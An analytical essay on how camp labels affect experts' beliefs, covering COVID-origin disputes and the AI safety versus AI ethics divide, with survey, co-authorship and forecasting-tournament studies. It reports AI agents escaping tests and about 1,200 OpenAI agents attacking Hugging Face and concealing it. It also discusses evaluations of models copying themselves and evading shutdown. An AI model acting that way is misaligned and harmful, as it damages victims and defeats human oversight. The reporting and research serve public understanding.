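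Even so, the results matched neither camp's account. Most experts favoured a natural origin, but the average respondent gave about a one in five chance to an explanation that scientists had publicly condemned as a conspiracy theory. An expert who judged colleagues' views by the *Lancet* letter would have greatly overestimated their certainty. Because the survey measured opinion only once, it cannot show whether anyone's estimate had changed since 2020, or whether the label had kept it from changing.

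### The camps change places

The memorandum's supporters gained power first. Rochelle Walensky, who co-wrote it, became director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in January 2021. In June 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, which had a Democratic majority, published a report on what it called the Trump administration's "embrace" of a "dangerous and discredited" herd immunity strategy.

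Republicans won the House that November, and a new subcommittee investigated the other side. After the subcommittee's final report, the conservative Daily Signal ran a headline saying that nearly every COVID-19 "conspiracy theory" was true. The article's evidence included the six-foot distancing rule, which Fauci admitted "sort of just appeared". That is a fair criticism of the rule, but it isn't evidence about where the virus came from. People who treat every mistake by one camp as support for everything the other believed are letting distrust spread between unrelated topics, as it did in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

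By 2025 the officials in charge had changed far more than the evidence about shielding or the virus's origin. That year Bhattacharya became director of the NIH, the post Collins had held when he wrote the "fringe" email. Kulldorff chaired the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines for part of that year, and the White House turned the government's COVID-19 website into a page arguing for a laboratory leak.

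Fauci appeared before a Senate committee on 29 July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Rand Paul (2026), he invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination 111 times, and the committee voted on 6 August to hold him in contempt. Paul chairs the committee and is one of Fauci's most persistent critics. His office also released messages in which, it says, Fauci told recipients to delete sensitive emails after reading them. If so, outsiders have lost part of the record of what officials privately believed. But hearings like this also give future officials a reason to avoid putting their doubts in writing.

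### Did the change of power affect funding?

EcoHealth Alliance is the clearest case. In April 2020 the NIH ended EcoHealth's grant for bat coronavirus research. It reinstated the grant in July but suspended it until the group met new conditions. In January 2025, before Bhattacharya took over the NIH, the health department barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, citing failures to report on and supervise the work. The dispute over the virus's origin had drawn attention to the grant, but breaches of the grant's terms would be a proper reason to stop funding the group whatever anyone believed about the origin.

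The NIH ended many more grants in 2025. That June, hundreds of its employees backed a protest letter called the Bethesda Declaration, modelled on Bhattacharya's Great Barrington Declaration. They counted 2,100 grants terminated since January, worth about $9.5 billion. Bhattacharya replied that they had misunderstood some of the policies but that respectful dissent was productive. The terminations began before he arrived, and many affected research on subjects the new administration disliked, including diversity, gender identity and vaccine hesitancy. They show that a change of government altered what the NIH funded, but not that the agency punished scientists for having opposed the Great Barrington Declaration.

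The opposite accusation, that Collins and Fauci used grants to keep sceptics of lockdowns quiet, also lacks direct evidence. Scientists may well have censored themselves because they feared losing money, but that would not show up in a list of rejected applications. Researchers could test both accusations by comparing how often signatories of each document won NIH grants before October 2020, between then and 2025, and afterwards. They would need to compare applicants with similar records who worked on similar subjects. If signatories' success rose and fell with their camp's power, that would be much stronger evidence than anything in the emails.

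## Is AI risk research divided by labels?

Open letters have also divided AI researchers. A March 2023 letter, signed by more than 30,000 people, asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Some of its strongest critics also study the dangers of AI. According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023), they objected that the letter focused on speculative risks and ignored harm the industry was already causing.

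Those critics belong, roughly, to the AI ethics research community, and the letter's supporters to AI safety. AI ethics is associated mainly with present harms and injustice, such as biased hiring software. AI safety is associated mainly with risks from increasingly capable systems, including the risk that people lose control of them.

Experts also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe such as human extinction, a probability often called "p(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero.

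People who agree about the risk of extinction don't always agree about regulation. An ethics researcher may agree with enthusiasts at AI companies that extinction is very unlikely, and with many safety researchers that AI should be strictly regulated. Bristow and colleagues think that safety and ethics researchers differ partly in how likely they consider uncontrollable AI to be and partly in their values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already disadvantaged.

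### What does "doomer" mean?

Critics apply "doomer" to people who worry that AI could cause human extinction, though some people who share the worry use it as shorthand. It can refer to any of these beliefs:

- Extinction is likely enough to justify costly precautions.
- Extinction will probably happen, but people should still try to prevent it.
- Extinction is inevitable, so there is no point in trying.

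Hardly anyone in the AI debate holds the last view, but many leading researchers hold the mildest one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". "Doom" is just as broad, since it can mean people using AI to make biological weapons or AI systems escaping human control.

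The label "doomer" is so broad that it can hide a large change of mind. Suppose a researcher lowers their p(doom), here the probability of extinction, from 60% to 15% after several years of reassuring evidence. The odds have fallen from 3:2 to about 1:6, but 15% is still high enough for critics to call this person a doomer.

The usual opposite is "accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI to develop faster. Some people call themselves "e/acc", short for "effective accelerationism". Others prefer "d/acc", which emphasises technologies that help people defend themselves. Journalists also write of "boosters", and people who fear AI sometimes call their opponents "AI risk deniers", taking the harsh word "denier" from the climate dispute.

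### Does the name turn a belief into an identity?

People who dislike the word "doomer" argue that it turns a belief into an identity. Someone who thinks, on the evidence so far, that extinction is fairly likely can revise that view next week, but if they are known as a doomer, becoming more optimistic may seem like deserting their friends. People already tend to believe what those around them believe, and a name makes it easier to treat people with similar opinions as a tribe.

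Defenders of the label reply that people who fear extinction spend a lot of money promoting a political programme, so others need a name for them. The alternatives are too broad. "AI safety" also covers people who work on everyday reliability, and "AI pessimist" would include ethics researchers who expect AI to do great harm but scorn talk of extinction. Some defenders also blame social media for the hostility and doubt that a politer word would reduce it.

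Giving a probability avoids some of these difficulties, because a person can move from 30% to 20% without changing sides. One proposal divides people into four bands, with boundaries at 2%, 20% and 80%. But a probability is useful only if everyone knows which outcome it refers to. Amodei's 25% is for things going very badly, which need not mean extinction, so it isn't directly comparable with Hinton's estimate.

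In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed many AI researchers off the record, described "doomer" as a slur that accelerationists use to make caution look low-status and opposed to progress. Sun thinks the word discourages impressionable young people from working on safety and has been an effective insult in Washington. Qureshi's summary of the interview adds that technical safety research seems better protected, partly because eminent scientists such as Hinton have spoken out. Sun's account is informed but impressionistic, and it doesn't establish how many people chose a different career because of the word.

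### The quarrel of September 2026

The argument reached a much larger audience when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that his post had more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

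*Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) describes new evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In one case, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the technology company Hugging Face and tried to cover it up.

Much of the public argument about AI risk was about people. Basu (2026) described President Trump's "war on AI doomers" in *I am the Hoax Buster*, and later called the president's policy an "accelerationist AI doctrine" in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (2026). Trump's allies then tried to make Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the face of "doomerism", according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO as face of AI*. Euronews published a guide to who was who, *Doomers vs boosters* (2026).

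Each side also questioned the other's motives. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, suggested Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said the fear was "becoming a panic". Johnston (2026) accused industry insiders and political groups in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* of amplifying attacks on people who warn about AI, but acknowledged that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry itself had imposed the story about extinction.

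Different companies have different interests, so Johnston and Ball could both be partly right. But some of these claims are easy to separate from the person making them. Even if someone had orchestrated Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's agents would still have attacked Hugging Face.

Writers outside government had similar quarrels. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the psychologist Steven Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". Pinker had already denied making personal attacks and listed arguments that AI might not be so dangerous. Part of their exchange was about whether Pinker had been insulting.

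This reporting shows that the labels have become political, but it mostly covers politicians, executives and commentators. Studies of research papers are better evidence of what has happened among scientists.

### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from 12 computing conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms associated with safety and 102 associated with ethics. After using a language model to discard irrelevant papers, they had 6,442 left. They classified each paper as safety, ethics or mixed according to which terms it contained, and classified each author based on their combined papers.

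Among authors with at least two papers, they reported homophily of 83.1%, and concluded that over 80% of collaborations stay within safety or ethics. They also reported that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. These figures make it possible to check what 83.1% measures. For every 100 links between the fields, they imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics:

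share within a field = (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

The result matches, so 83.1% of co-authorship links join two people in the same field, and the other 16.9% cross between fields. On the homophily index from the salt dispute, AI researchers therefore score 0.169 − 0.831 = −0.66, compared with −0.67 for the salt researchers.

The fields may not be equally divided, even though the two numbers are almost identical. The salt study grouped authors by their conclusions about one question, whereas Roytburg and Miller grouped them by topic. Groups based on topic can look sharply divided without any hostility, as heart surgeons and dermatologists would on this measure. The numbers expected by chance also differ. If authors chose partners at random, about 39% of the salt collaborations would have been within a group, compared with about 51% for two groups the size of Roytburg and Miller's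 safety and ethics authors.

Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% were mixed rather than purely safety or purely ethics. This is consistent with Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure only if they left these people out of it or assigned each of them to one side. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed, so many authors must have written about safety in one paper and ethics in another. Crude search terms probably explain some of this, since "testing" counted as safety and "copyright" as ethics. But if those terms misclassified some authors as mixed, they may also have misclassified others as purely safety or purely ethics.

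### Do a few people hold the fields together?

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% on 88.1%. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile and depends on a few people.

Most research networks depend on a few people, however. When the researchers kept the same network but shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. The real figures were slightly but significantly higher. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the share for the top 1% to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

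Another result suggests that the two communities are not completely separate. The table shows how many pairs of authors are within five links of each other.

| Pair of authors | Connected within five links |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One from each field | 16.9% |

The two fields are somewhat separated, since fewer cross-field pairs were connected than the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. But an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher, so ethics researchers seem to form a collection of small groups more than a single tribe.

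### Neglect or hostility?

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) searched papers for evidence of what researchers think of people they don't work with, which co-authorship cannot show. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

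A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and gave it two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously it discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Counting scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high gives four categories. The breakdown by field below is calculated from the study's percentages and leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

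| Category | Discusses the other field | Combines their concerns | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | About 1,690 | About 1,680 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

Of the papers, 95.4% were disengaged and less than 1% were confrontational. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.5% of them were. In published research, the fields therefore seem to mostly ignore each other.

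"Ignore" may be too strong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scores cannot show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper about making a robot more reliable would count as disengaged for not mentioning racial bias, even if the topic was irrelevant to the work. "Radical confrontation" has a similar problem. One example is an ethics paper's argument that people who fear loss of control assume abilities that real AI systems often lack, which is an ordinary scientific objection that safety researchers could answer with evidence.

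The classification is also less certain than the exact counts make it look. The researchers themselves scored 272 of the papers, including every paper the model had first placed outside disengagement. Their agreement with the model was 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if they were convinced. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the two sets of scores were no longer independent.

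Still, only a very large error would change the main result. Even if the model had missed two confrontational papers for every one it found, confrontational papers would make up less than 3% of the total. A more serious limitation is that reviewers and editors discourage insults. Researchers who are polite in a journal may be hostile on social media, which the study did not cover.

### Are sceptics unfamiliar with the arguments?

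One reason for neglect may be that many AI experts don't know what safety researchers have written. Field asked 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". The table gives the average agreement with some of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

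| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differed much less over whether AI systems would try to preserve themselves than over whether people could switch them off. Describing the disagreement this way is more useful than "doomers" against "boosters" because it identifies a question researchers can investigate. The experts also agreed more than those labels imply. About 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought people generally overstated those risks.

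The clusters are groups of answers that tend to go together, not two separate groups of people. The same correlations would appear if most experts held moderate views and only a few held a consistent set of extreme views.

Experts who knew less about safety concepts were less worried. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts knew it well or fairly well. Those more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in opinion.

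Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The concepts also come from the safety community, so knowing their names may partly reflect who someone's colleagues are. Many experts seem to have considered one of these concepts without learning its name, since 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. Reading a short passage about the risks also barely changed the experts' answers, so familiarity may matter less than it seems.

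The sample was small and unrepresentative. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Field mentions name-calling such as "doomer" as a sign that the debate has become tribal, but did not ask whether the experts identified with a label. The survey therefore cannot be used to connect labels with beliefs.

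For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to find out why so few study how AI affects real people. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than those who study society or governance. But respondents from different disciplines largely agreed on how serious four possible harms were, including human extinction, and 77 of the 93 said they worked in more than one research area. Most participants came from a conference designed to bring safety and ethics together, so these results probably exaggerate the agreement in the wider field.

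### Does money follow the camps?

Ethics researchers complain that concern about extinction attracts money and attention that should go to people AI is already harming. Bristow and colleagues report that safety advocates dispute that this imbalance exists. They also say that companies have penalised some researchers for raising ethical problems, and that talk of extinction can help AI companies by making their products sound powerful. Bo and colleagues quote a participant who said of a shared conference that "the safety groups have money and presence".

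These are complaints and impressions, and none of these studies compares how often applicants from each field win grants or get jobs. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left funding out of their analysis, though they acknowledged that it might be a main cause of confrontation.

Funding could also favour one field even if no funder takes sides. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues estimated that a computational study costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon an experiment on how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Ethics researchers have a stronger tradition of studying affected people, so a general shortage of money would probably hurt them more.

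Supervisors can have a similar effect. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an adviser who mainly wanted to improve benchmark scores. The student planned to include social questions while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis. This pressure concerned topics and methods, and the student might have felt it even if the labels "AI safety" and "AI ethics" had never existed.

To test whether the label alone affects reviewers' judgment, researchers could write one grant proposal, describe it as AI safety in half the copies and AI ethics in the other half, and compare the scores reviewers give it. This would be easier in AI than in most disputes, because a project on preventing chatbots from giving harmful advice could accurately be described as either.

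### Could different questions explain the divide?

Much of the separation probably comes from the division of labour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only the ethics papers used words about racial disparity and facial recognition, while only the safety papers discussed catastrophic risks and "backdoor" attacks, in which someone plants a hidden weakness in a model. People who work on such different problems would seldom write papers together even if they admired one another.

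The papers that did discuss the other field tended to be about a problem the two fields share. About a third of the bridging and confrontational papers dealt with teaching AI systems human values or moral reasoning, compared with about a tenth of the disengaged papers. A fifth of the disengaged papers, but none of the bridging or confrontational ones, dealt with making models robust against attack. Researchers seem to engage with the other field when it is relevant to their own work, sometimes to cooperate and sometimes to object.

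Different research questions may not fully explain the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. Both fields study how to make an AI system's decisions understandable, whether benchmarks measure what they should, and how to prevent misuse. Yet 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field. Whatever the cause, researchers who miss each other's results on the same problem may waste time rediscovering them.

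A label effect would be easiest to detect among these shared problems. Researchers could take papers that use similar methods to explain a model's decisions, and check whether authors cite papers from their own field more often than equally relevant ones from the other. Different research questions could not explain such a preference, though habit, separate conferences or personal acquaintance still could. Different questions may explain the almost identical figure for AI, but not the separation among salt researchers, who were all working on the same question.

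## Do AI experts change their minds when they meet opposing arguments or new evidence?

Co-authorship records and one-off surveys can show what positions AI researchers hold, but not whether they change their minds. Measuring that requires asking the same people for a probability at least twice, with a reason to reconsider in between. Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has done this through a tournament, a structured debate and a panel survey.

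### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They included specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

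*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither AI specialists nor superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The two groups had often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen after that.

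Some readers thought the tournament had not been a fair test. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that AI was only one of a dozen topics they had to divide their time among. Peter McCluskey, who took part, said he had spent so long among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to justify that view to intelligent people who thought AI was mostly hype.

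### Putting two camps to work together

The institute next tried an adversarial collaboration, a study designed jointly by people who disagree. They agree in advance what would count as evidence for each side, and each side must show it can describe the other's view fairly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a forum post that proposed trying the method on AI risk.

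Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the collaboration in April and May 2023 with 11 people they called "skeptics" and 11 they called "concerned". They describe it at length in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published their article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and had stood out for reasoning well and being cooperative. For the concerned group, the researchers wanted people likely to give more than a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The groups therefore differed in profession as well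 as opinion, so it is hard to attribute a failure to agree to either difference alone.

"Existential catastrophe" meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change those views. The researchers moderated about 35 of these calls and intervened a few times when discussion became combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why AI could make this century decisive, and most attended three sessions with AI risk experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

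### Small changes, often for other reasons

The table shows the probabilities participants gave for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The skeptics put in far more hours than the concerned group and heard more of the other side's arguments, yet their median forecast hardly moved and their mean forecast fell. The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

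Those six changed their minds for several reasons, not simply because the skeptics persuaded them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three said they had become more hopeful because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. A fourth had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. The debate may have contributed to some of these changes, but nobody can say how much because the study had no comparison group that followed the news without debating.

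The episode is still evidence that people in the concerned camp can change their minds. At least three of them changed their estimates in response to events, and one went from 60% to 30%. Modest changes in belief are also normal in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried the method, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

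### Had they heard it all before?

Each group understood the other's arguments well enough to repeat them. At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics and concerned participants gave similar accounts of the case for low risk: extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and most of the evidence is theoretical. They also gave similar accounts of the case for high risk, including that progress has been fast, that nobody knows how to give an AI system reliably safe goals, and that competition discourages caution.

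So simple ignorance probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Some participants did complain that the other group misunderstood them, and a person can list an argument without grasping why others find it compelling. But hearing the argument for another 40 hours would probably not have helped much.

Experts may keep their views after hearing an argument because they had already taken it into account. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a small survey that fits this explanation. Audience members at Harvard in March 2026 answered questions before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

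They matched the answers of 89 people. The results below leave out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

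The four groups started with similar estimates, so starting near the top of the scale does not fully explain why the experts' estimates stayed the same. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models pick up human values by learning from human writing.

Only two experts moved, which is weak evidence for that conclusion. The "experts" also rated their own knowledge after the event, when newcomers might have felt they had known less than they thought. Participants chose one of seven ranges, so someone who went from 42% to 58% would appear not to have moved. There was no comparison group, and the speaker was an author of the study. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

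It is also unclear from this pattern whether belonging to a camp kept experts from changing their minds. They may have kept their views because they had already heard the arguments, or because they had a public position to defend. An argument that was new to everyone would distinguish between these explanations better than a talk about a published book.

### What would change their minds?

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that events would answer, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. A good crux has to be both important and reasonably uncertain. A question about an event that would alarm everyone but almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux, because people can expect to learn little from waiting to see whether it happens.

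To compare questions, the researchers used a measure called value of information, which is how far someone expects the answer to move them, averaged over the possible answers. Their example is a concerned participant who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. This person thinks there is a 20% chance of some event that would lower the figure to 6.2%. If the event does not happen, the figure rises to 29.7%. The average comes back to where it started:

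0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If a person's probabilities are consistent, the credence they expect to hold next year, on average, equals their credence today. If they expected it to be lower, they ought to lower it now. Learning how the crux resolves would still move their credence, by 18.8 points in one direction if the event happens and 4.7 points in the other if it does not.

The researchers measured that movement on a logarithmic scale, because they considered a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their published values match the following formula, in which p is the current probability and q the probability after learning the answer:

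size of change, D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

value of information = P(event) × D if it happens + P(no event) × D if it does not

With base-10 logarithms, D is 0.0536 for the fall to 6.2% and 0.0025 for the rise to 29.7%. The value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. An infallible oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

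That was typical. For at least half the people in each group, the best question available was only 5% to 10% as informative as an oracle. This is less disappointing than it may sound, because the questions covered only the next seven years of a period lasting until 2100.

The same arithmetic limits how far anyone could expect the skeptics to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%, because that alone would put the probability-weighted average of their future estimates above 0.1%. A skeptic who expects to stay close to 0.1% is therefore being consistent, and that expectation is not by itself a sign of stubbornness.

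### The best shared crux

The question that did the most to bring the camps together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant and picked out the pair in the middle.

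| | Skeptic | Concerned participant | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining the pair's forecasts gave the event about a 22% chance, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than now, or roughly 5% of the gap. (Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, slightly more than their inputs imply on this simple measure.)

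If evaluators found the abilities, the pair would end up further apart in percentage points. They would move closer only if 2030 arrived without such a finding and the concerned participant became less worried. The average of one point also includes much larger movements in both directions.

Still, the answers to this question show what kind of evidence each side finds persuasive. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would sway them. If evaluators found these abilities, the median skeptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The escapes and attacks by AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026 resemble part of what the question describes. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether they have changed their forecasts as they predicted.

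Those predictions may be unreliable. Most concerned participants did not expect new policies to change their forecasts much, yet some lowered their forecasts during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention. They also gave inconsistent answers about how they would update if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two incidents by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of catastrophe in that case at 37%. After about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%, lower than the group's initial forecast.

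People in the same camp could also interpret the same event in opposite ways. The researchers asked how a year of worldwide economic growth above 15% by 2070 would affect the risk of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others that such AI had become dangerous. The same growth figures would therefore lead some forecasters to raise their risk estimates and others to lower them, and you could not predict which from their camp.

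### Whose change of mind would count?

For both the skeptics and the concerned group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers, including Soares, would halve their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

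The figures below express each question's value as a share of an oracle's, for the median person in each group.

| Who changes their mind | Value to skeptics | Value to concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters become more worried | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers become less worried | 0% | 2.43% |

The median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6% if the alignment researchers halved theirs, and rise to about 32% if they did not. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question said they would not change their estimates at all. One wrote, "They seem to think very differently to me," and added that it would depend on why the researchers had changed their estimates.

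This looks like source discounting, and in the skeptics' case it is close to the complete disregard that prevented agreement in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations. But the simulated scientists ignored one another's data, while the skeptics ignored a change of opinion. The skeptics said they would respond to dangerous behaviour in real systems, so evidence could still change their minds if it did not require them to trust the other camp's judgement.

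Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign that something surprising had come to light than simply follow their friends. That is a sensible way to use other people's expertise. A superforecaster has reason to trust people with a record of accurate predictions, and a safety researcher has reason to trust people who know the technical problems. But these reasons for trust matched the camps almost perfectly, so we cannot tell from the answers whether participants were trusting good judgement or their own side.

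### Did the names "skeptic" and "concerned" matter?

At least one participant disliked the group labels. This skeptic, who gave a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes and explained, "I consider that I'm risk concerned". Another skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who knew these people only as AI skeptics might assume they thought the danger was imaginary.

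Participants with the same label also differed widely. At the start, the most worried skeptic forecast 3% and the least worried concerned participant forecast 4%, so they were much closer to each other than to most of their own side, at least in percentage points. The skeptics' lowest forecast was one in a billion, 30 million times smaller than their highest.

The camps also agreed far more about the distant future. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI caused extinction, halved the human population or made people's lives miserable on average. These are the median probabilities.

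| When one of these outcomes first happens | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

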